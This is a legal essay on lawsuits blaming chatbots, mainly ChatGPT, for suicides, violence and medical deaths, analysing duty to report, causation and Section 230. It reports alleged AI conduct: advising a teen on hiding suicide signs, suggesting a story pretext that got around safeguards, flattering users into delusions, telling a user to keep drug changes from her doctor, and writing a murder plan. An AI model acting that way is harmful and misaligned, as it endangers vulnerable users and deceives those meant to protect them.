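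Parts of the complaint rest on inference, because Doe did not have the chat logs when her lawyers wrote it. They worked from emails and other material the man had sent her or copied her on. In the introduction, they state that a human reviewer restored an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But OpenAI's email about the restoration does not mention a human reviewer, and the titles come from a screenshot he sent about four weeks later, so those conversations may not have existed when OpenAI restored the account in August.

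The title about fetuses may also be less sinister than it sounds. The complaint lists documents the man generated about his medical theories, several of which concern pregnant women whose sleep apnoea deprives their babies of oxygen, and the conversation could easily have been about that. Similar material might have set off the weapons flag by mistake, which would make the August reversal reasonable. "Violence list expansion" is harder to explain innocently. The logs that a judge ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers should answer most of these questions.

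Doe's separate claims for failure to warn are weak. She had urged the man in July 2025 to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a professional, so she probably already suspected most of what she would have learned from a general notice about delusions. The complaint alleges that warnings would have allowed earlier intervention by "users, third parties, and Defendants themselves", but OpenAI did not need its own warning to intervene. The allegation about Defendants concerns OpenAI's failure to act and belongs with the entrustment claim. Doe also wants OpenAI to warn other people whom its records identify as the man's targets. Such a warning could be very valuable to anyone who does not know he has written about them.

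### Surveillance and false reports

The main objection to a duty to protect is that a company would have to monitor every user to find the dangerous ones it must report. It would also report far too many people if it could be sued for each attack it missed but for few of its false alarms.

Because few users plan attacks, even accurate screening could send the police mostly false reports. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. The company's software detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, which produces nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If employees then read every flagged conversation, keep the nine real alarms and clear 99 per cent of the false ones, the police would still receive 109 reports, only about 8 per cent of them correct. The other 100 people might include novelists and people with obsessive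 fears of hurting someone, and an unexpected police visit to a person in a mental health crisis can itself end in violence.

People might also stop confiding. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hold back. Some evidence supports him. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in a 2014 paper that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. One comparison between states cannot settle the matter, and a chatbot does not treat anyone as a psychiatrist does, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

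Plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI already monitors conversations, since its software flagged both the Tumbler Ridge shooter and Doe's former boyfriend. A duty that began only when an employee concluded that a user was dangerous would add no surveillance. Federal law already takes this approach to child abuse images, requiring online services to report those they know about but not to search for them. Intent to kill is much harder to recognise than an illegal image, so a similar law on threats would need to protect companies that misjudge a user in good faith.

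But under that answer, a company could avoid the duty by no longer monitoring conversations. Courts could prevent this by holding companies responsible for what they should have known, but that would again push companies to monitor everyone. No wording of the duty avoids both problems. Actual knowledge seems the better trigger for calling the police, because companies have other reasons to keep monitoring, including design claims like Joshi's. The surveillance objection is most serious for her case, where OpenAI would have had to pick Ikner out from its other users, and less serious for Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already read the messages. If the order British Columbia wants, to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, required new monitoring, the objection would apply there too.

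Companies can also take less drastic steps than calling the police, such as closing an account, asking a second employee to review it or having the chatbot refuse to discuss a named person. Taking one of these steps by mistake would cause an innocent user some inconvenience, so a court could reasonably expect a company to act on weaker evidence than a police report would need.

The objection is weakest in Doe's case because she gave OpenAI a name and an email address, so it needed to examine only one account. However, a stalker could send an identical message about his victim, and a company that closed accounts on request would give abusers another way to harm their victims. A sensible duty would require OpenAI to read the account when someone makes a detailed report, and to act on what it finds there.

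## Causation when the user or a third person acts

A plaintiff must prove both that a chatbot company breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove in these suits because the last act was usually the user's, either suicide or an attack on another person. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation.

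To decide causation, courts first ask whether the death would have happened without the company's conduct. If not, they ask whether that conduct is linked closely enough to the death for liability. The second question is necessary because every death has many causes. For example, Adam Raine could not have confided in ChatGPT without an internet connection, but nobody would hold his internet provider responsible.

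### Would the death have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. California juries use the substantial-factor test, which the state's Supreme Court endorsed in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old who drowned. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only or main cause.

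Under California's test, conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The test therefore differs from the but-for test mainly when each of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down, neither fire is a but-for cause, but both are substantial factors.

Causation depends heavily on which alternative the jury compares with what happened. The Raines have to prove that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had lacked the alleged defect, for example if it had encouraged him to let his family find out about his plan. They do not have to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. OpenAI could respond that he would have found the same material elsewhere. That is plausible for facts on public websites, but much less so for personal advice to hide a plan from his parents.

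### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death. Courts treated crimes similarly, reasoning that the criminal was responsible. Both rules now have exceptions.

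A defendant remains liable for harm caused by another person's act if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving by young listeners was a foreseeable risk of its contest. This exception helps the families most. If OpenAI was careless because a suicidal teenager might act on its chatbot's replies, it can hardly argue that his suicide was unforeseeable.

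A special relationship can also make a defendant responsible for a suicide. *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968) allowed a claim against a psychiatric ward over the death of a patient who had recently attempted suicide. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend that responsibility to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has less control over a user than a pastor has over a parishioner. The Raines can distinguish *Nally* because the plaintiffs there mainly complained that the pastors had failed to send the man to a psychiatrist, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse.

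The remaining exception covers an impulse that the defendant induced. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a man killed himself after the defendants had allegedly threatened and humiliated him. The California appeal court held that a defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A merely careless defendant is liable under this exception only if it caused a mental condition in which the victim could not control the impulse. Weeks of calm planning in a transcript would suggest that the user still had control, even if the chatbot helped with the plan. The exception therefore fits Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions better than Adam's preparations.

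Four of the coordinated suits (Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti) also rely on section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which The Volokh Conspiracy summarises as covering deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide. Breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence in California, but the plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the death. The conduct must also be deliberate, and because software legally has no intentions, the families would have to attribute the intent to people at OpenAI.

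A Massachusetts criminal case suggests that the most important lines in a transcript are the chatbot's replies when the user hesitates. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had encouraged her boyfriend's suicide in text messages. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter based on a phone call in which she told him to resume an attempt he had abandoned, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Because he had already stopped, it was easier to attribute his death to her. A family's lawyer should therefore look for moments when the user hesitated, such as Adam's alleged wish to leave something out for his family to find.

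### The same messages as evidence for both sides

Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. According to allegations summarised by Fortune, he told it about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024, and after an attempt in March he asked how to hide the signs and ChatGPT advised him. Without that advice, someone might have noticed. His parents can therefore argue both that ChatGPT influenced his wish to die and that its advice prevented a rescue. The rescue argument seems stronger because it doesn't require the jury to decide where his despair came from.

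OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit relies on what Adam wrote about his past. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the company as saying he told ChatGPT that, for several years before he used it, he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts. He also allegedly wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not prove that he would have died anyway. A 2002 review by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House found that between 0.5 and 2 per cent of people treated in hospital for self-harm died by suicide within a year, and that group is at much higher risk than people with suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier thoughts is that he told ChatGPT about them, which also made the danger easier to foresee. His messages about people ignoring him help OpenAI to blame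 others, but they also suggest that he wanted someone to notice, which supports his parents' argument that a chance to rescue him was lost.

Jurors will need the surrounding conversation to weigh any of this, and the public may eventually see more of it. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. In a December update, it noted that the Raines wanted to keep only selected parts of the transcripts sealed.

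A user who survives can testify about how a chatbot's reply affected him. Michael Lines attempted suicide on a day when, according to his Tech Justice Law complaint, ChatGPT told him "You've made your choice." He can say how he understood that reply and whether it changed his mind. OpenAI can cross-examine him, and a jury may discount testimony from someone who stands to gain. Adam's parents, by contrast, have to infer their son's reaction from what he typed next.

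### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI pleads that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company cites its rules that minors need a parent's consent and that users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

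Under California product law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against discussing self-harm and its moderation software, which scans for such discussion, weaken that defence, because a company has little reason to prohibit or monitor a use it does not expect.

The evidence that Adam bypassed safeguards is more useful to OpenAI, because a disguised request is harder to refuse. But The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam got around the safeguards by saying he was writing a story, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. If the transcript confirms that report, OpenAI can hardly argue that Adam acted independently in disguising his requests.

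Breach of the terms is an even weaker defence. California lets minors disown most contracts, and a maker cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for personal injury. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also cites limited liability, which has the same problem. The wrongful death claim also belongs to Adam's parents, who may not have agreed to any terms.

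These facts can still reduce what OpenAI owes even if they don't defeat the claim. According to Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, the company has also pleaded comparative fault, which asks the jury to divide responsibility. In California, each defendant pays only its share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a child's companionship. If a jury valued that loss at $10 million and assigned half the fault to Adam and others, OpenAI would owe $5 million.

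The reduction could be much larger when a user attacked someone else. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man who was shot outside a bar sued it for poor security, and the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the gunman and 20 per cent to the bar. If California law governs the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI could lose on causation and still pay only a small share of the families' non-economic losses.

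### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. Maggy Krell, the state legislator who wrote the bill, said that AI had already "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

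*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reprinted by Public.Law, still expressly preserves other defences, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". A company may also present evidence of other people's fault. Under the statute, OpenAI cannot argue that GPT-4o wrote a reply on its own and that nobody at the company is responsible, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the reply. A jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

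The statute removed the defence that the AI acted independently, which would probably have failed anyway because California already makes people liable for harm they cause through lack of ordinary care. It also seems to have little effect on Raine. OpenAI blames Adam's use of ChatGPT, not the model's independence, and Adam died before the statute took effect, so the company could object to applying it to his case.

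### Persuasion, delusion and a followed instruction

The suits differ in how they link a chatbot's replies to a death. The October 2026 suit over epilepsy medicine concerns the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that her parents allege she followed GPT-4o's plan for coming off her medicine. She worried that the medicine affected her speech, and she had job interviews ahead after learning that Amazon was eliminating her role. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor, then praised her for declining a blood test. She died about two weeks later.

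| | Persuasion (Raine) | Reinforced delusion (Soelberg) | Instruction followed (Wan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the replies allegedly changed | Adam's decision, and his family's chance to stop him | What Soelberg believed about his mother and himself | What Wan took, and what she told her doctor |
| Evidence outside the conversation | Relatives, friends, medical records | Relatives, medical records, videos he posted | Medical examiner's finding, blood level, prescriptions |
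| OpenAI's likely alternative explanation | Suicidal thoughts from years before | Mental decline since 2018 | Epilepsy itself, and her own wish to stop |
| Was the last act a suicide or a crime? | Yes | Yes, both | No |

Wan's case looks the easiest to prove. Her parents have to show only that she did what ChatGPT recommended and that this contributed to her death, not that it changed what she felt or believed about herself. If the dates in the transcript match her prescriptions and the alleged blood level, jurors can follow the connection step by step. No rule about suicide bars her parents' claim, because she was trying to improve her speech, not to die.

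The medical link is still open to dispute. According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medicine. The level of the drug in her blood was allegedly well below the laboratory's stated range. Her parents' experts could add studies of groups. If stopping treatment multiplies the risk of death by R, and the added risk is the only difference between the groups, the chance that stopping caused a particular death is:

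(R − 1) / R

A doubled risk gives a probability of causation of exactly 50 per cent, so a plaintiff relying on statistics alone must show that the risk more than doubled. Edward Faught and colleagues found in 2008 that mortality among people with epilepsy was about 3.3 times as high during periods when they did not take their medicine as prescribed. The probability would then be (3.3 − 1) / 3.3, or about 70 per cent. An expert could start from this figure, but it does not prove causation, because it covers deaths from all causes and people who skip medicine may differ in other ways.

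OpenAI's better argument may be that Wan would have stopped anyway, as she had her own reason and declined the blood test herself. The alleged advice to keep the change from her doctor matters a great deal to that argument, because a doctor could have offered another medicine. Law360 also reports an allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, but this does little to establish causation, since a licensed doctor's bad plan would have had the same effect.

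Causation is harder to prove in other medical suits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a suit over a fatal overdose in which the mother of the user, Sam, complains that ChatGPT gave him false information and that it did not actively encourage him to get help. Her first complaint resembles the Wans' case, but to prove the second she must show that he would have accepted help. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He must prove that earlier treatment would have prevented it.

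It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a user's delusion than that the user followed its instructions, because the belief may have existed before the conversation. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, acknowledges that his mental health declined from 2018, with unsafe drinking and suicidal behaviour. The estate's complaint describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe". According to Courthouse News, the bank acting for his mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it out, which implies that the thinking began with him.

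Soelberg's vulnerability does not excuse OpenAI, since a defendant must take its victims as it finds them. His estate still has to show that ChatGPT's replies made a difference to what he did. The most useful evidence would be the first message that describes his mother, Suzanne Adams, as a threat. If ChatGPT wrote it, the connection to her death is fairly direct. If Soelberg wrote it and ChatGPT agreed, the estates need evidence that he had doubted the idea before ChatGPT agreed with it. Adams's estate has one advantage over his, because she never used ChatGPT and OpenAI cannot blame her for relying on it.

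Persuasion seems the hardest to prove. A suicidal person may look for agreement, and the transcript can't show what he would have decided if the chatbot hadn't agreed. A case can also fall into more than one category. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. A plaintiff with both kinds of reply could rely on the plan if the evidence about the delusions proved weak.

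### Would a call to the police have prevented the attack?

The Tumbler Ridge families have to prove what the police would have done with a report from OpenAI in June 2025. Police have said that officers visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and once seized guns there but later returned them. OpenAI could argue that another report would have changed nothing. The families could reply that officers who had already seized guns from that address would probably have taken a report about gun violence seriously.

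The families' claim about the chatbot's replies depends on different evidence. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) noted that the contents and dates of the shooter's second account were not public. Plaintiffs have since quoted a conversation from the day of the attack. If most of the planning took place in the second account, closing the first did little to stop it, and the families have a stronger argument that better checks on returning users would have stopped it.

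### Population figures and research on risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, so small changes in method could alter the numbers substantially.

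These figures are good evidence that suicide among users was foreseeable, at least for deaths after October 2025. But they provide no evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, because people may turn to it when they are already in crisis and the estimate has no comparison group.

Some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. The worldwide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or nearly 1,400 a week. Many of those people would have written to ChatGPT in their last days, so several dozen lawsuits cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the overall risk of suicide.

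By the same arithmetic, a chatbot could cause many deaths even if statistics could not prove that it caused any particular one. If it raised every user's risk by 5 per cent, it would add 3,600 deaths a year, but the chance that it caused any given death would be only 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5 per cent. No family could win on the statistics alone, so families need evidence about the individual case, and transcripts matter most for this purpose.

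Research has not settled whether using chatbots makes suicide more or less likely. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, about 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. In a 2025 trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. The trial was also too small and short to measure an effect on suicide, since at the worldwide rate a group that size would have less than a 1 per cent chance of even one suicide in four weeks.

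Evidence on delusions points more clearly to harm for some users. A March 2026 review in The Lancet Psychiatry found that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional beliefs, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to a report in The Guardian cited by eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Researchers have not established that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. The current evidence therefore helps Soelberg's estate, which alleges that ChatGPT deepened an existing illness, more than it helps Allan Brooks, whose lawyers plead in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he had no history of mental illness.

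Directly challenging a delusion can also make a vulnerable person withdraw, according to the same reporting, so a plaintiff cannot assume that a more sceptical chatbot would have prevented the harm.

### Expert testimony on causation

Federal judges applying Rule 702 follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). They consider whether the expert's method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

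*Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's leading case on speculative expert opinion, requires judges to exclude opinions that are speculative or based on material that cannot reasonably support them. *People v. Kelly* (1976) also requires a new scientific technique to have general acceptance in its field. An expert on medical causation must be able to say that the alleged cause was more likely than not a cause of the harm, not just a possible one.

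Companies will probably want courts to treat these cases like suits over drugs or chemicals, in which the plaintiff must first show that the substance can cause the disease at all. Few experts could show from current research that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Plaintiffs can argue that the comparison is wrong because nobody needs an epidemiological study to accept that one person can talk another into something. That argument is sound for a direct exchange about hiding a plan, but it is weaker for a claim that months of flattery produced a psychosis, because jurors cannot judge such a claim from ordinary experience.

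A psychiatrist testifying in Raine would probably use a psychological autopsy, the established method of reconstructing a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew him. Dated messages are much better evidence for this than relatives' memories. But the method has no reliable error rate for estimating how much each cause contributed to a suicide, so an expert who put ChatGPT's contribution at 60 per cent would risk having that testimony excluded. An opinion that particular replies deepened Adam's isolation at particular times would be much less likely to be excluded.

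To reach even that opinion, the psychiatrist must consider other possible causes, including conflict at home, illness and medication. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute between social media companies and the teenagers suing them in California over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. A judge can exclude details that would mainly embarrass a family, but cannot exclude everything that might explain a death. The family's own expert will also have had to ask about those possible causes.

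## Whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes

Section 230, a US statute from 1996, shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he met on the defendant's website. The Ninth Circuit held that his mother could not sue the company over what its users had posted. A ChatGPT conversation usually has no other users in it, and OpenAI's model writes every reply. To use the same defence, OpenAI has to argue that the replies are legally someone else's words.

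### The three conditions

Under Section 230, the provider of an interactive computer service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, calls this sentence vital to protecting platforms from liability for their users' posts. A defendant has to meet three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
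2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. A different "information content provider" supplied that information.

Chatbot companies easily qualify as providers of an "interactive computer service", because the definition includes any system that gives multiple users access to a server. A claim generally treats a company as a publisher if the company could have avoided liability only by reviewing, editing or removing content. Most of the argument about chatbots is over who supplied the information.

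*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes the definition of an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of information. A text can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses its Section 230 immunity for it.

Almost any website helps to "develop" its users' posts in some sense, so courts had to narrow the word. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people looking for shared housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, the court held that requiring these answers through a drop-down menu gave the company an active role in creating discriminatory content. But the company kept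 its immunity for discriminatory preferences that some users volunteered in a blank comments box.

Under the resulting material contribution test, as Tushnet describes it, a website becomes a co-developer of its users' content if it contributed materially to what makes that content unlawful. Supplying a text box is not enough. A website that loses immunity can still win its case, as Roommates.com did in 2012, when the same court held that the housing law did not apply to people choosing who to live with.

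### The argument for immunity

A chatbot company could argue as follows:

1. A model produces its reply from the user's prompt and from patterns in its training text.
2. Other people wrote the prompt and the training text.
3. Software that processes other people's information by neutral rules does not create or develop it.
4. The reply is therefore information provided by someone else.

The statute gives this argument some support. Its definition of a service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so Congress expected some processing. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a business's star rating, which Yelp calculated from users' reviews, was still the users' information. On this view, a chatbot's reply is also calculated from other people's information, though in a much more complex way.

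Strangers wrote only part of the material used to train a chatbot. Companies also pay for example replies and ratings to train their models on, and plaintiffs blame this stage of training for sycophancy. Even the text that strangers wrote may not count as "provided" under Section 230. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit required that the author hand over the information in circumstances suggesting that it was meant for publication online. Someone whose old blog post ended up in a training set did not give OpenAI a reply to publish to Adam Raine.

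The premise about neutral processing is weaker still, because the model composes new sentences. If it had only two plausible choices for each of 100 tokens, it could write 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, different replies. Copying cannot explain a long personal conversation, although models sometimes reproduce memorised passages. A novelist also learns to write by reading other people's books, and nobody thinks the writers of those books provided the novel.

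Brown reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not cover a chatbot's output. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Cox's opinion carries little formal weight because judges interpret the text that Congress passed. Volokh's view is notable because he is not generally hostile to the companies, since he thinks the First Amendment should protect chatbots' output.

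### The Bouck ruling on Meta's advertising tool

The closest ruling so far concerns fraudulent adverts for shares. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that adds its own text, images and video to an advertiser's message. In March 2026 a federal court in California accepted that the scammers had inspired the added text, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the order and says it could be read as leaving Section 230 little role when a model produces something new.

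Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the conclusion unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created an unlawful advert through its AI tool. The court also relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which a judge had refused immunity on narrower grounds. The plaintiff in *Forrest* had alleged that Meta's tools determined what the finished adverts looked like, according to the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy.

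Meta won on Section 230 in a related case, *Suddeth*. The law firm Finnegan explains that the plaintiffs in that case had not adequately alleged that Meta helped create the ads, only that it spread them. Goldman reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs eventually lost too, because the court held that federal securities law preempted their claims.

*Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on allegations, so no other judge has to follow it. Its reasoning applies even more readily to a chatbot than to Meta, because the scammers gave Meta a fraudulent message to publish, whereas Stein-Erik Soelberg was asking ChatGPT questions.

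### Four kinds of reply

How well the immunity argument works depends on how much of the harmful text came from somewhere other than the model.

Suppose ChatGPT searches the web and repeats a paragraph from a forum word for word. Someone on the forum wrote it, so OpenAI has a good claim to immunity for it. A family could answer that OpenAI's system selected the paragraph for their child, but courts disagree about whether selection is enough to defeat immunity. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit allowed some claims over harmful content recommended to a child, with *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which a New York appeal court refused to take that approach. The server record may show which page the model retrieved, while a screenshot might show only a link or no source at all.

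If a chatbot summarizes a source, OpenAI could rely on the word "digest" in Section 230 and on the ruling on Yelp's star ratings. That seems reasonable if the summary is faithful, because the harmful statement was already in the source. If the model added the harmful statement, OpenAI materially contributed to it. A lawyer would have to compare the source with the summary sentence by sentence. In Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, the Munich Regional Court has already held Google directly responsible for such additions, in a preliminary ruling on AI search summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026).

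Character.AI lets users write descriptions of characters for other people to talk to, so a stranger may have contributed to a character's replies. If the stranger wrote that the character urges people to hurt themselves, the company can compare that instruction to the comments that Roommates.com's users volunteered, though the comparison is imperfect because the model still had to write the sentence the victim read. If the description said only that the character was a queen from a fantasy series, the stranger supplied a name and a manner, and the company has very little basis for claiming Section 230 protection. Sewell Setzer allegedly rewrote some lines himself, and he would be the provider of those lines.

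Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her epilepsy medicine. She supplied the question and some facts about herself, and no third party wrote the plan. To claim immunity, the company would have to argue that the training text makes the plan someone else's information. If that were enough, no company would be responsible for anything its model wrote, and the words "in whole or in part" in Section 230's definition of a content provider would mean almost nothing.

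Cases in which the user tricked the chatbot are harder. Reason quotes Jess Miers, a specialist in Section 230, as saying that liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and "the user deliberately circumvents them". The magazine also cites Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators. Miers has a fair point about blame, but juries can already consider it when they decide whether the company was careless and how to divide the fault. Section 230 is a poor way to deal with it because the statute doesn't protect a company from liability for content it is responsible "in part" for creating, as a co-creator would be.

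### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also argue that their claim does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a crash that killed three young men, whose car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100. The court held that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role in publishing messages, and that Snap had made the filter itself. The parents could not have sued Snap for publishing other users' pictures of dangerous driving.

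Plaintiffs cannot always avoid Section 230 by calling a claim a design claim. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), the family of a teenager who killed himself after anonymous bullying sued the company behind a messaging app. The Ninth Circuit let the family sue over the company's false promise to unmask bullies, but held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims because the harm came from what other users had written.

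In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let negligence claims against social media companies go forward in California state court, holding in *Social Media Cases* that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them (Kuhl, 2023). She allowed the claims even though she did not consider the platforms products. It was "critical" to her decision that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged harm from design features. She acknowledged that some allegations could be read as describing harm from either design or content. A teenager's eating disorder, for example, might come from the way an app keeps her scrolling or from the posts she sees.

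Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California reached a similar result the following month, according to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023). She considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and the lack of default limits on session length.

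The social media litigation has since gone much further than the chatbot cases:

- In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child's mental health through allegedly addictive features, according to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Claims Journal (2026) puts the total awarded there and in a New Mexico case at more than $381 million.
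- On 10 April, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence to the state's suit over Instagram's design.
- Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the California verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports its argument that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms.
- On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals from rulings in the federal litigation that had partly denied it immunity. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for a panel that held it had no jurisdiction to hear them yet.

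*The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 suits could continue after the August ruling. The panel did not decide whether the lower court had applied Section 230 correctly.

The August ruling matters for Gavalas, the Soelberg estate's suit and Tumbler Ridge, which are all in federal courts in California. If a judge there refuses a chatbot company immunity, the company ordinarily has to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal that decision. The families could then obtain server records and internal messages before any appeal. In state court, OpenAI could ask an appeals court to step in early, but that court could decline.

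Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because platforms will face long, expensive suits before they can establish immunity. Masnick and Beadon (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, similarly see early dismissal of bad cases as the main value of Section 230. The expense is a serious concern for a small forum, which might remove lawful posts to avoid it, but less so for OpenAI and Google, which can afford to defend a suit to the end.

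The design argument is simpler in some ways for chatbots than for social media, because there are usually no other users' posts to separate from the company's features. Even if a court decides that a chatbot's replies are third-party information, a claim about missing age checks should survive, and so should the claim that OpenAI ought to have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that a website had failed to warn a woman about rapists who used it to find victims, because a warning would not have required the company to change anything its users had posted.

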